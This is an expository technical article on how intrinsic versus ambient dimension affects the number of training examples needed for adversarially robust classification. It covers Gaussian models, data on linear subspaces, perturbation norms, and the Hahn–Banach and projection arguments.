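# Intrinsic and ambient dimension in the sample cost of adversarially robust learning

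## Robust learning, sample cost and the two dimensions

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "truck" to a photograph. Machine-learning systems learn these rules from labelled examples. Many classifiers that are accurate on new inputs fail when someone deliberately makes small changes to those inputs. Researchers call the changed inputs adversarial examples. A classifier is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct under every change up to a permitted size.

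*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. It found that a model needs more examples to be both robust and accurate than to be accurate alone, and still more when each input has more features. Images have a high ambient dimension because every pixel is a feature, but they vary in comparatively few ways, so their intrinsic dimension is low. The question is which of the two dimensions determines how many examples robust learning needs.

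### Robust risk and its sample cost

A colour photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If an adversary may change each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range, people will hardly notice. The images within the adversary's reach form the photograph's perturbation set, and 8/255 is the perturbation budget, written ε. This budget limits the max-norm (ℓ∞), the largest change to any single coordinate. The other common choice is the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the length of the perturbation vector. The two norms can differ greatly when there are many coordinates. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, some 55 times its max-norm.

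The robust risk of a classifier is the probability that the perturbation set of a fresh input contains at least one point that the classifier mislabels. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary error rate. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, because that would mean searching the whole perturbation set, so researchers run several strong attacks and measure the fraction of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this fraction is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since someone may find a better attack.

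Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, distinguishes two definitions of a "wrong label". Under the usual one, the classifier must give every point in the perturbation set the label of the original input. Under the other, it must give each perturbed point that point's own true label. The definitions differ if, for example, a few strokes turn a handwritten three into an eight. They agree whenever the allowed perturbations are too small to change the true label. The results below use the first definition.

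The robust sample cost is the number of training examples, n, that a learner needs to bring its robust risk within a stated distance of the best achievable, with high probability over the draw of the examples. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives a current formal definition, in which "best achievable" means the lowest robust risk of any classifier in a fixed class, and a single n must work for every data distribution. Much of the theory on intrinsic dimension instead studies the n needed for a fixed family of distributions.

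### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

The ambient dimension, D, is the number of coordinates of an input, which is 3,072 for the cat photograph. Almost all lists of 3,072 numbers look like static. The intrinsic dimension, k, is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and the set on which the data lie is called the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues put k at roughly 20 for the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class. The difference D − k, here about 3,050, is called the codimension, and several theorems about curved manifolds depend on it.

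Turning the cat's head slightly or dimming the light gives another plausible photograph, so these perturbations are on-manifold. Adding a faint pattern of static is an off-manifold perturbation, because no camera would take the resulting image. Most perturbations mix the two, but very unequally. A perturbation in a random direction has on average only k/D of its squared length along the manifold, which is less than 1% for these numbers. Nearly all the dimensions in which the adversary can change the image therefore lead off the manifold, where there are no training data.

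The claim that images lie exactly on such a set is a disputed idealisation, but estimates of k for images are low. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated k at 7 to 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and at 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours of each image were used. The exact figures are unreliable because they vary widely with the method. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), estimates for the digit 1 alone range from about 8 to 85. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a technique based on diffusion models and estimated k at 97 for MNIST as a whole, which is still far below 784.

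There is direct evidence that the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy depends on k rather than D. Pope and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of two dog breeds, and set k by fixing all but 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's inputs. Networks trained on pictures with larger k needed more examples to reach the same test error. When they held k at 128 and increased the image size from 16 to 256 pixels a side, which multiplies D by 256, the number of examples needed hardly changed. The experiment did not test robustness to an adversary, who can change coordinates that ordinary learning can ignore.

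### The Gaussian model

The best-known case for a dependence on D comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their model has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1 with equal probability. An unknown vector θ of length √D is the mean of the first class, and −θ is the mean of the second. An input is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate:

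x = yθ + σg, where g is a standard Gaussian vector in D dimensions.

Each entry of θ can be pictured as +1 or −1, which gives θ the required length, √D. The case of interest is σ of order D^(1/4). In high dimension, the noise in any one coordinate is then much larger than the class signal, so the label can be reliably identified only from the coordinates taken together.

In this regime, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the resulting vector w as the weights of a linear classifier, which outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this classifier's error is at most 1% with high probability, provided σ is at most a small enough constant times D^(1/4).

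Max-norm robustness requires more examples. The learner averages the n label-weighted inputs, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that this average is a robust classifier, again with error at most 1%, once n reaches a constant times ε²√D. This holds for budgets between ¼D^(−1/4) and ¼, and below that range one example still suffices. For a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for robust learning therefore grows as √D, while ordinary learning still needs only one. Going from CIFAR-10 images to the 150,528 coordinates of a standard ImageNet photograph would multiply the number needed for robust learning by seven.

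The reason lies in how errors in the learned weights combine. After n examples each weight equals the true entry of θ plus an error of typical size σ/√n. While that error is larger than 1, three amounts decide the fate of a fresh input:

- The class signal contributes about D to the weighted sum, on the correct side.
- The noise in the fresh input contributes about σ²√D/√n, on either side. Its D terms have random signs and mostly cancel.
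- The adversary can shift the sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about εσD/√n. Nothing cancels here, because the adversary picks the sign of each change to match the sign of the weight.

When σ is D^(1/4), the fresh noise is about D/√n. This is comparable to the signal even at n = 1, and a modest constant in front of σ makes it harmless. The adversary's shift is about εD^(5/4)/√n. Keeping it below the signal, D, requires √n to exceed εD^(1/4), so n must be of order ε²√D. The adversary exploits many small errors in the weights at once, so their effects add up even though each error is irrelevant to ordinary accuracy.

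For example, when D is 3,072 and σ is half of D^(1/4), or about 3.7, the noise in each coordinate is nearly four times the signal. A classifier built from one example typically errs on fewer than one in a thousand fresh inputs. An adversary with a budget of one third, in units where each entry of θ is ±1, raises its error rate to about one half. If the classifier averages ten examples instead, the same adversary has practically no effect.

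No learning algorithm can reduce the number of examples that averaging needs by more than a logarithmic factor. Schmidt and colleagues draw θ from a standard Gaussian and prove that any learning algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, has an expected robust risk of nearly one half if n is below a constant times ε²√D/log D. Given the n examples, the posterior distribution of θ is a Gaussian centred on μ, a shrunken version of the sample average. Conditional on those examples, a new positive input therefore comes from a Gaussian centred at μ, and a new negative input comes from the same Gaussian centred at −μ. If every coordinate of μ is at most ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract μ from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so the learner can only guess. With few examples the coordinates of μ are small, of order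 √n/σ. The logarithm appears because the condition must hold for the largest of D random coordinates.

This adversary needs to know the training examples but never looks at the classifier. One fixed perturbation per class defeats every learning method.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network reached almost perfect robust accuracy on the training set but only 47% on test images, where its ordinary accuracy was about 87%. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy. Robust accuracy has since improved, and one of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined reaches 71% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, but a large gap remains. These experiments show that robust accuracy needs more data than ordinary accuracy, but they do not test the √D dependence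 because nobody varied D.

### What the model leaves open

The √D gap applies to one family of distributions. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in September 2026 that, in the worst case over all distributions, robustness increases the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor, and they note that the Gaussian gap belongs to a distribution-specific setting. The two results are consistent because the worst case already requires many samples without an adversary, whereas ordinary learning in the Gaussian model requires very few.

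Another model by Schmidt and colleagues shows how much the family matters. Each input coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class pattern slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need about √D examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust at the perturbation budgets they can withstand at all. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes any max-norm perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too, even though the ambient dimension is the same in both models. When the researchers added a similar thresholding step to networks for MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, the networks needed significantly fewer examples to become robust, but the step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

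The main limitation of the Gaussian model for the present question is that its noise has the same strength in every direction, so the data fill all D dimensions and k equals D. Because the two dimensions are equal, the proof does not show whether the D in √D counts coordinates or directions of variation. Schmidt and colleagues note that their lower bound might be avoided because real images may be less noisy, or because a learner may have prior information about θ. If the data were confined to a few directions and the learner could find out which, that would be information of this kind.

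### Sample cost, achievable risk and network size

Robust learning can be "hard" because it needs many examples, because even the best possible classifier has high robust risk, or because reaching the lowest possible robust risk takes a large network. Any of these can be true without the others, but discussions of whether robustness is "hard" often conflate them.

In the Gaussian model, robust learning can fail because no good classifier exists or because the learner has too little data to find one. Suppose the entries of θ are ±1. If ε reaches 1, the adversary can move both class means to the origin, and the robust risk is one half for every classifier, however many examples the learner has seen. At any fixed ε below 1, a classifier with θ as its weights has a robust risk that shrinks towards zero as D grows, so the learner lacks only the data to find a good classifier. Sample-cost results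 concern this second case.

Network size is a separate question from sample cost. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) consider data in which points from the two classes are always at least 2ε apart. Assigning each input to the class with the nearest point is then perfectly robust, and a ReLU network with roughly nD parameters can robustly classify n training examples. But they proved that a network may need a number of parameters exponential in D to achieve low robust risk on new inputs, even when a flat boundary separates the classes.

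The law of robustness, a related result by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, also concerns the number of parameters. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as saying that, for a broad class of distributions, a model needs many more than nD parameters to fit n noisy training labels and still vary smoothly between them. For networks with a single hidden layer, this comes to about one neuron per training example. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves this bound up to a logarithmic factor, without restricting the size of the weights. Smoothness is a property of the trained function, and *Does Order Matter* treats its link to robust risk on fresh inputs as a separate problem.

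Li and colleagues showed that when the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold, the exponent in the network size falls from order D to order k, and they proved that it can fall no further in general. Low intrinsic dimension therefore greatly reduces the number of parameters needed, but their theorems do not cover how many examples a learner would need to find such a network.

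## Data on a linear subspace under Euclidean perturbations

In the Gaussian model k equals D, so we cannot separate their effects. The simplest way to separate them is to let the data lie on a k-dimensional linear subspace V while the adversary can perturb points in all D dimensions. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the lowest achievable robust risk and the number of examples a learner needs are the same as in a k-dimensional problem, so they do not depend on D.

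### Ignoring the coordinates off the subspace

Suppose first that V is spanned by the first k coordinate axes, so that every input is a list of k numbers followed by D − k zeros. In photographs with a black border, for example, the border pixels are zero in every image, but an adversary can brighten them. For any classifier f, let f* be the classifier that sets the last D − k coordinates to zero and then applies f. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) proves that the robust risk of f* is never higher than that of f.

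To prove this, suppose an adversary makes f* err on an input x by adding a perturbation δ. Since f* discards the off-subspace part of δ, the error must come from the remaining part, δ′. If δ′ is no longer than δ, it is also within the budget, and the adversary could make f err by adding it to x. So f fails under attack on every input where f* does.

Dobriban and colleagues state the result for any norm, but the argument works only if deleting the off-subspace part does not lengthen the perturbation, as the previous paragraph assumed. Some norms violate this condition. Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and the size of a perturbation (a, b) is |a − b| + |b|/10. Then (1, 1) has size 0.1, but deleting its second coordinate gives (1, 0), which has size 1. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the same labels on the data as one that uses the sign of x₁. An adversary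 with budget ε can shift x₁ − x₂ by at most ε but can shift x₁ by 10ε, so ignoring the second coordinate makes the classifier much less robust.

This norm is artificial. For every ℓp norm, including the Euclidean norm and the max-norm, setting some entries of a vector to zero cannot increase its length, so the result holds whenever V is spanned by coordinate axes.

Real data have no reason to line up with the pixel axes, so the more useful case is a rotated subspace. There f* first projects its input orthogonally onto V. By Pythagoras, the squared Euclidean length of a perturbation is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts in V and off V, so projection never lengthens it and the proof goes through unchanged. (The max-norm has no such guarantee on a rotated subspace.)

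The reduction applies to any distribution on V and to both linear and non-linear classifiers. A learner who knows V can project every input onto V and use any k-dimensional method, so the extra D − k dimensions don't make the problem harder for that learner. They also don't make it easier, because the adversary can always stay in V.

The best decision boundaries cross V at a right angle. If the data lie on a line in a plane and the boundary crosses that line at 45 degrees, a data point at distance 1 from the crossing is only 0.71 from the boundary. If the boundary is perpendicular to the line, the distance is 1.

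### The number of examples for two Gaussian classes

We can calculate how many examples this saves using two equally likely Gaussian classes inside V with means μ and −μ, where μ has length m. The noise has standard deviation σ in each of the k dimensions of V and is zero outside V. The learner again averages the n label-weighted inputs and uses the result, w, as the weights of a linear classifier, here called the signed-mean classifier.

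The best attack on a linear classifier moves the input straight towards the boundary, which brings it closer by ε. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the exact robust error for a general norm. For the Euclidean norm and weights in V it is

Φ(−(w·μ/|w| − ε)/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and w·μ/|w| is the distance from a class mean to the boundary.

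If w pointed exactly along μ, that distance would be m. But w has an error of typical size σ/√n in each of the k directions, which adds up to a vector of length about σ√(k/n). Most of this error is perpendicular to μ, so it tilts w away from μ. The cosine of the angle between them is about

c = 1/√(1 + σ²k/(n m²)),

and the robust error is therefore about Φ(−(m·c − ε)/σ).

This formula does not contain D and depends on k and n only through the ratio k/n, so doubling the intrinsic dimension doubles the number of examples needed for the same robust error. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) similarly found that, in the limit where n and the dimension grow in a fixed proportion, the robust error of robustly trained linear classifiers fell steadily as the ratio of examples to dimensions rose.

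As n grows, c approaches 1 and the robust error approaches Φ(−(m − ε)/σ). Dobriban and colleagues proved that no classifier can do better on two balanced classes like these, provided ε is below m. The signed mean therefore converges to the best possible classifier. This convergence is specific to the Euclidean norm. Dan and colleagues point out that under the max-norm, the robust risk of the same rule generally levels off above the optimum.

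As an example, let m = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 1, so the adversary can move a point by half the distance from a class mean to the ideal boundary. Setting k = 20 is consistent with Salvatore and colleagues' estimate for one class of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the approximate robust error, with the ordinary error in brackets, when the noise fills 20, 216 or all 3,072 dimensions.

| Dimensions with noise | n = 5 | n = 50 | n = 500 | Unlimited data |
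|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% (8%) | 18% (3%) | 16% (2%) | 16% (2%) |
| 216 | 66% (28%) | 35% (8%) | 18% (3%) | 16% (2%) |
| 3,072 | 80% (44%) | 69% (31%) | 40% (10%) | 16% (2%) |

With 50 examples and noise in 20 dimensions, the error in w has a length of about 0.6, while the mean itself has a length of 2. With noise in all 3,072 dimensions, the error has a length of about 7.8, so w points mostly in a wrong direction. The robust error is then 69%, which is worse than the 50% from giving every input the same label. The signed mean needs 256 examples to bring the robust error down to 50%, compared with two when k is 20. It needs 7,680 to reach the 18% that 50 examples give on the subspace.

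The middle row is a more cautious guess for a whole image collection. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, used principal component analysis, which finds the linear subspace that captures the most variance. They needed 98 dimensions to capture 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 to capture 95%. For MNIST, they needed 86 and 153. A linear subspace that contains a curved set must have more dimensions than the set's intrinsic dimension, and these subspaces still leave out 5% to 10% of the variance.

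The ordinary errors in the table also rise with the number of noisy dimensions, so noise in all D dimensions would require many more examples even without an adversary. Comparing how many examples each task needs to come within one percentage point of its own optimum isolates the effect of robustness. With k = 20, ordinary accuracy takes about 28 examples and robust accuracy about 120. With noise in all 3,072 dimensions, ordinary accuracy takes about 4,300 and robust accuracy about 18,400. In both cases, robustness multiplies the number of examples needed by a little over four.

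Dan and colleagues derived a general formula for this factor. For large n and Euclidean perturbations, it is about exp((m² − (m − ε)²)/(2σ²)), or 4.5 for the numbers above. The factor doesn't explicitly depend on the dimension, but it can become very large if m and ε grow with the dimension. They also proved that the excess robust risk of the best possible learning method is proportional to the dimension divided by n, up to lower-order terms. Applied inside V, this result means that no algorithm can remove the dependence on k.

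### Learning without knowing the subspace

So far the comparison has assumed that w lies in V. Adding a component orthogonal to V would not change predictions on clean data, because the data lie in V, but it would help the adversary. If w_V is the part of w in V, an attack with budget ε on w is as effective as one with budget ε|w|/|w_V| on w_V alone. In the example, an orthogonal component as long as w_V would raise the robust error with unlimited data from 16% to 28% and leave the ordinary error at 2%.

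A learner usually does not know V, but several standard linear methods still produce weights with no off-subspace part. Their weights are linear combinations of the training inputs, so they lie in V if all the inputs do, even when there are too few examples to identify V. The signed mean is one such method, which is why five examples give a usable classifier in the table although they span at most five of the 20 dimensions.

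Support vector machines, which choose the separating boundary farthest from the nearest training point, have the same property. If the weights had an off-subspace part, deleting it would shorten the weight vector without changing any training output. A point's distance to the boundary is its output divided by the length of the weight vector, so every training point would be farther from the boundary. The original boundary therefore cannot have been the farthest from its nearest training point.

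Gradient descent on a linear model reaches the same result. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, note that the gradient of the training loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, every update therefore keeps them in V, even if each step uses a random subset of the examples or the method adds momentum. With the logistic loss, a standard choice for classification, the weights end up pointing in the same direction as those of the support vector machine if a linear boundary can separate the classes.

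Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations converges to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent on clean data. It converges much faster, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/log T on clean data. For a linear model on separable data, then, ordinary training also eventually finds the Euclidean-robust classifier.

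Starting from zero matters because gradient descent never changes any part of the initial weights that lies outside the subspace. Melamed and colleagues show that this part remains after training in networks with random initial weights. The form of the update also matters, because methods that rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately can push the weights out of a subspace that is not aligned with the coordinate axes.

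For methods without this property, the learner can find V first. Any k linearly independent points in V span it, and k random draws from a Gaussian on V are linearly independent with probability one. With k = 20, the learner can compute V exactly from 20 inputs, without their labels, and project all later inputs onto it before classifying them. This works only if the inputs lie exactly on V, with no noise in other directions.

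The saving also holds for non-Gaussian data. Dobriban and colleagues proved that, for any data distribution, a linear classifier's robust error on the training set differs from its true robust error by at most about √(D/n), for all linear classifiers at once. This holds because shifting a flat boundary by ε gives another flat boundary, so the adversary does not make the family of classifiers any richer. Projecting the data onto V changes the bound to √(k/n). A learner that minimises robust training error can therefore come within η of the best linear classifier's robust error using on the order of k/η² examples, whatever D is.

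*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) considers classes that each lie close to their own low-dimensional subspace, rather than all sharing one, and builds a robust classifier from clean training points that lie exactly on these subspaces. Its adversary is stronger than a Euclidean one because it may also make large changes parallel to a subspace. Ten classes with k = 20 each would together span at most 200 dimensions, so even a learner that treated them as a single subspace would work in far fewer than 3,072 dimensions.

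### The gap that remains inside the subspace

Replacing D with k reduces the number of examples robust learning needs, but for some families of distributions, it still needs many more than ordinary learning, by a factor that grows with k. In the example above, the factor stayed at about four because m, σ and ε were fixed.

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied classes that a linear boundary can separate with perfect robustness. They constructed distributions for which any linear learning method has robust error of at least a constant times the dimension divided by n, while a support vector machine has ordinary error of at most a constant divided by n. The result covers Euclidean perturbations, and on a subspace the relevant dimension is k, so the gap between robust and ordinary learning is of order k rather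 than D.

In these distributions the perturbation budget fills the gap between the classes, so only one boundary is perfectly robust. The learner must see examples near the edges of both classes to locate it, and the number it needs grows with the dimension. Ordinary learning does not need those examples because many other boundaries separate the clean data perfectly.

If the classes are farther apart than the perturbation budget requires, the gap can disappear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed a simple learner that attacks each training example in turn. If the attack succeeds, the learner adds the attacked example, multiplied by its label, to its weights. Its robust error is at most of order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data and γ is the margin left after the attack. Under Euclidean perturbations this bound depends on neither D nor k, so when γ is large relative to Δ, robust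 learning can need few examples even if the intrinsic dimension is high.

The √D gap of Schmidt and colleagues shrinks in the same way. Suppose the first k coordinates hold a k-dimensional copy of their model, with a mean of length √k and noise of order k^(1/4), and the remaining coordinates are zero. V then lines up with the axes, so the projection argument holds even for their max-norm adversary. One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, and robust accuracy takes about ε²√k examples, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of ε²√D. For k = 20 and D = 3,072, √k is about 4.5 and √D is about 55.

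A Euclidean adversary with a budget of half the length of the mean leaves a gap of the same order in this model. By the formula for the signed mean, the robust error stays above one half until n exceeds σ²k/(3m²), which is again of order √k when m² = k and σ² is of order √k.

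## How the perturbation norm and the orientation of the subspace change the answer

Under Euclidean perturbations, the orientation of V makes no difference, because orthogonal projection never lengthens a perturbation. In other norms, the ambient dimension D can affect the sample cost in two ways. The adversary's budget may grow relative to the signal as D grows, even if the adversary never leaves V, and the adversary may also gain by leaving V. For data on a linear subspace, the size of the budget matters a great deal, but leaving V helps the adversary only against a badly chosen classifier, where it can help a lot.

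### The budget relative to the signal

Copying each coordinate of k-dimensional data D/k times puts the data on a k-dimensional subspace V of D-dimensional space. Software does this when it enlarges an image by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. In that case, V consists of all images that are constant on every block.

The extra pixels do not help a max-norm adversary. The learner can average each block and apply any k-dimensional classifier to the averages. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no block average does either. The adversary can also reproduce any attack on the small image, with the same ε, by changing all the pixels in a block equally. The lowest achievable robust risk and the number of samples needed for robust learning are therefore exactly those of the k-dimensional problem.

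Enlarging the image weakens a Euclidean adversary. To shift one of the original coordinates by t, the adversary must now shift D/k pixels by t, which takes a perturbation of length t√(D/k). A budget of ε on the enlarged image is therefore equivalent to a budget of ε/√(D/k) on the original.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves this for MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b × b block. If every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within a Euclidean distance ε for some share of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within bε for the same share, and the converse also holds. The proof uses the two conversions just described, enlarging and block averaging. The theorem is about the best achievable risk, but the same conversions turn a learning algorithm for either image size into one for the other, so the number of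 samples needed is also the same when ε is scaled by b.

The result is different if the data keep the same Euclidean length as D grows. Suppose we copy each coordinate D/k times and divide everything by √(D/k). To recover the original coordinates, the learner must average each block and multiply by √(D/k), which also multiplies the adversary's change. A max-norm budget of ε then acts like a budget of ε√(D/k) in the original problem. The table shows the equivalent budgets in the original coordinates when k = 100 and D = 10,000. Its first row is the black-border case from the previous section.

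| How the extra coordinates arise | Max-norm budget ε acts like | Euclidean budget ε acts like |
|---|---|---|
| Adding zeros | ε | ε |
| Copying | ε | ε/10 |
| Copying and rescaling | 10ε | ε |

A fixed budget per pixel can therefore make the task impossible. Suppose the two class means have entries of +1 and −1 in the original 100 coordinates. After copying and rescaling, each pixel of a class mean is 0.1 or −0.1. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can move both means to the origin, so no number of examples helps. Without the rescaling, the adversary would need a budget of 1. The dimensions k and D are the same in both cases, so they do not by themselves determine whether robust learning is possible.

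At smaller budgets, rescaling can make the number of examples needed depend on D. In a k-dimensional copy of Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, a max-norm budget of b requires on the order of b²√k examples. Substituting b = ε√(D/k) gives ε²D/√k, which is proportional to D. Their result covers only values of b from ¼k^(−1/4) to ¼, over which the number of examples needed rises by a factor of √k.

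Dobriban and colleagues showed that, for two Gaussian classes with equal noise in every direction, the best linear classifier against a max-norm adversary takes its weights from the class mean after moving each coordinate towards zero by ε. A coordinate smaller than ε gets no weight, and all the weights are zero once ε reaches the largest coordinate. The signed mean's error under max-norm attack generally levels off above the optimum because, with more data, the signed mean converges to the original class mean, which usually points in a different direction from the shrunken one.

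Copying models an increase in image resolution better than rescaling does, because pixel values stay between 0 and 1 at any image size. Rescaling is better for inputs with a fixed Euclidean length whose signal is spread thinly over many coordinates.

Trained classifiers do not always reach the limits that these arguments allow. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes linear classifiers that tell threes from sevens. Enlarging the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side multiplied D by more than 50 but did not change how visible the adversarial perturbations were. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, neural networks without adversarial training became far easier to fool as the digits were enlarged. After adversarial training, the Euclidean budget they could withstand doubled each time the side length doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels,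 as the theorem predicts. The extra vulnerability therefore came from the training method, not the larger D.

The same experiments also compared two datasets with nearly equal D. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 coordinates and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes the difference to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images, which appear to lie near higher-dimensional manifolds.

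Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes and attacked networks trained at each size. At higher resolutions, a smaller mean squared change per pixel fooled the networks, including those designed for robustness. If the larger images only contained copies of the smaller images' pixels, this quantity would stay constant for the best possible classifier. But sharper photographs also contain new detail, so the intrinsic dimension k may have risen along with the ambient dimension D. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

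### Linear classifiers and the Hahn–Banach theorem

In both copying examples, averaging the blocks removes any advantage the adversary gains by leaving V. We can see whether this is possible for every subspace and norm by comparing an adversary who must stay in V with one who has the same budget and may leave it.

A linear classifier assigns each point v of V an output ℓ(v), a weighted sum of v's coordinates. Many weight vectors w in D dimensions give the same outputs on V and differ only off V. An adversary who stays in V can shift the output by up to εC, where C is the largest value of ℓ on vectors in V of norm 1. An adversary who may leave V can shift it by up to ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\*, the dual norm of w, is the largest value of w·δ over all D-dimensional perturbations δ of norm 1. Dobriban and colleagues use the dual norm to write the robust risk of a linear classifier for a general norm.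 For max-norm perturbations, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The dual norm is at least C, because the second adversary has more perturbations to choose from. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is always a w for which the two are equal.

The proof adds one dimension at a time. Let u be a direction outside V, and let t be the output we assign to it. We need |ℓ(v) + t| to be at most C‖v + u‖ for every v in V, so each v restricts t to an interval centred at −ℓ(v) with half-width C‖v + u‖. For any two points v and v′, the centres are at most C‖v − v′‖ apart. By the triangle inequality, this is no more than the sum of the two half-widths, so the intervals overlap. Closed intervals on a line that overlap in pairs have a point in common, and we can take t to be that point. Repeating the step D − k times gives the full weight vector.

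So for any norm, every linear classifier on V has an extension to D dimensions against which the adversary gains nothing by leaving V. With the artificial norm in the previous section, the classifier that used x₁ − x₂ was such an extension, and the one that ignored the second coordinate was not.

Orthogonal projection can be a very poor extension. Suppose V is a line in 10,001 dimensions, in the direction of a unit vector u. One bright pixel holds half of the squared length of u, and the other 10,000 pixels share the other half equally. The bright pixel then has the value 0.707, and each faint pixel has the value 0.00707. The classifier must find the position of an input along the line. Two ways of doing so are:

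- Orthogonal projection uses u itself as the weights. Their absolute values sum to about 71, so a max-norm adversary can shift the output by 71ε.
- The best weights read only the bright pixel and multiply it by 1.41. They give the same output on every point of V, but the adversary can shift it by only 1.41ε.

An adversary who stays on the line can also shift the output by 1.41ε, so no weights can do better. If the two classes are at positions +1 and −1, orthogonal projection fails once the adversary can change each pixel by 0.014, while the best weights fail only at 0.707, which is enough to erase the bright pixel.

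The signed mean, support vector machines and gradient descent from zero all produce weights in V (see the previous section). When V is a line, these weights are all multiples of u. Having weights in V makes these methods safe against Euclidean perturbations, but here it also makes them about 50 times more sensitive than necessary to max-norm perturbations.

Training against the max-norm adversary corrects this because it includes the adversary's shift ε‖w‖\* in the training loss. If two weight vectors agree on V, the one with the smaller dual norm therefore has the lower loss. A learner that minimizes this loss exactly finds the best extension without identifying V first.

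The number of examples doesn't depend on D either. In any norm, an attack on a linear classifier only shifts its flat boundary within V, so the convergence bound of Dobriban and colleagues holds with k in place of D, even if the learner doesn't first project the data onto V. The best robust error can still depend on D if the attack budget is large relative to the signal.

The dual-norm formula and the convergence bound come from the robustness literature. The Hahn–Banach theorem is standard functional analysis. The conclusions about subspaces follow from combining these three results.

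### Non-linear classifiers and the Kadets–Snobar theorem

An elementary argument extends the result to every classifier. Let f be any classifier on V, and call a point of V safe if f gives the same label to all points of V within distance ε of it. Two safe points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and f would have to give it two labels.

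Therefore, no point of the D-dimensional space lies within ε of two safe points with different labels. We can give every point within ε of a safe point that safe point's label, and label the remaining points arbitrarily. The resulting classifier resists every D-dimensional perturbation on all the inputs where f resisted perturbations within V. A learner who knows V thus needs exactly as many examples as in the k-dimensional problem with the same norm.

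This argument relies on V being flat, because the midpoint must lie in V. On a curved manifold, the midpoint of two data points usually lies off the manifold, where f is undefined.

The construction is also impractical, since labelling an input requires searching for a nearby safe point. A simpler method is to map each input onto V with a linear projection P, which leaves the points of V where they are, and then apply f. P need not be orthogonal. Its norm ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a perturbation. The robust risk of the combined classifier at budget ε is at most the robust risk of f within V at budget ε‖P‖. For the line in the example above, orthogonal projection has a max-norm of about 50, while the projection that reads only the bright pixel has norm 1.

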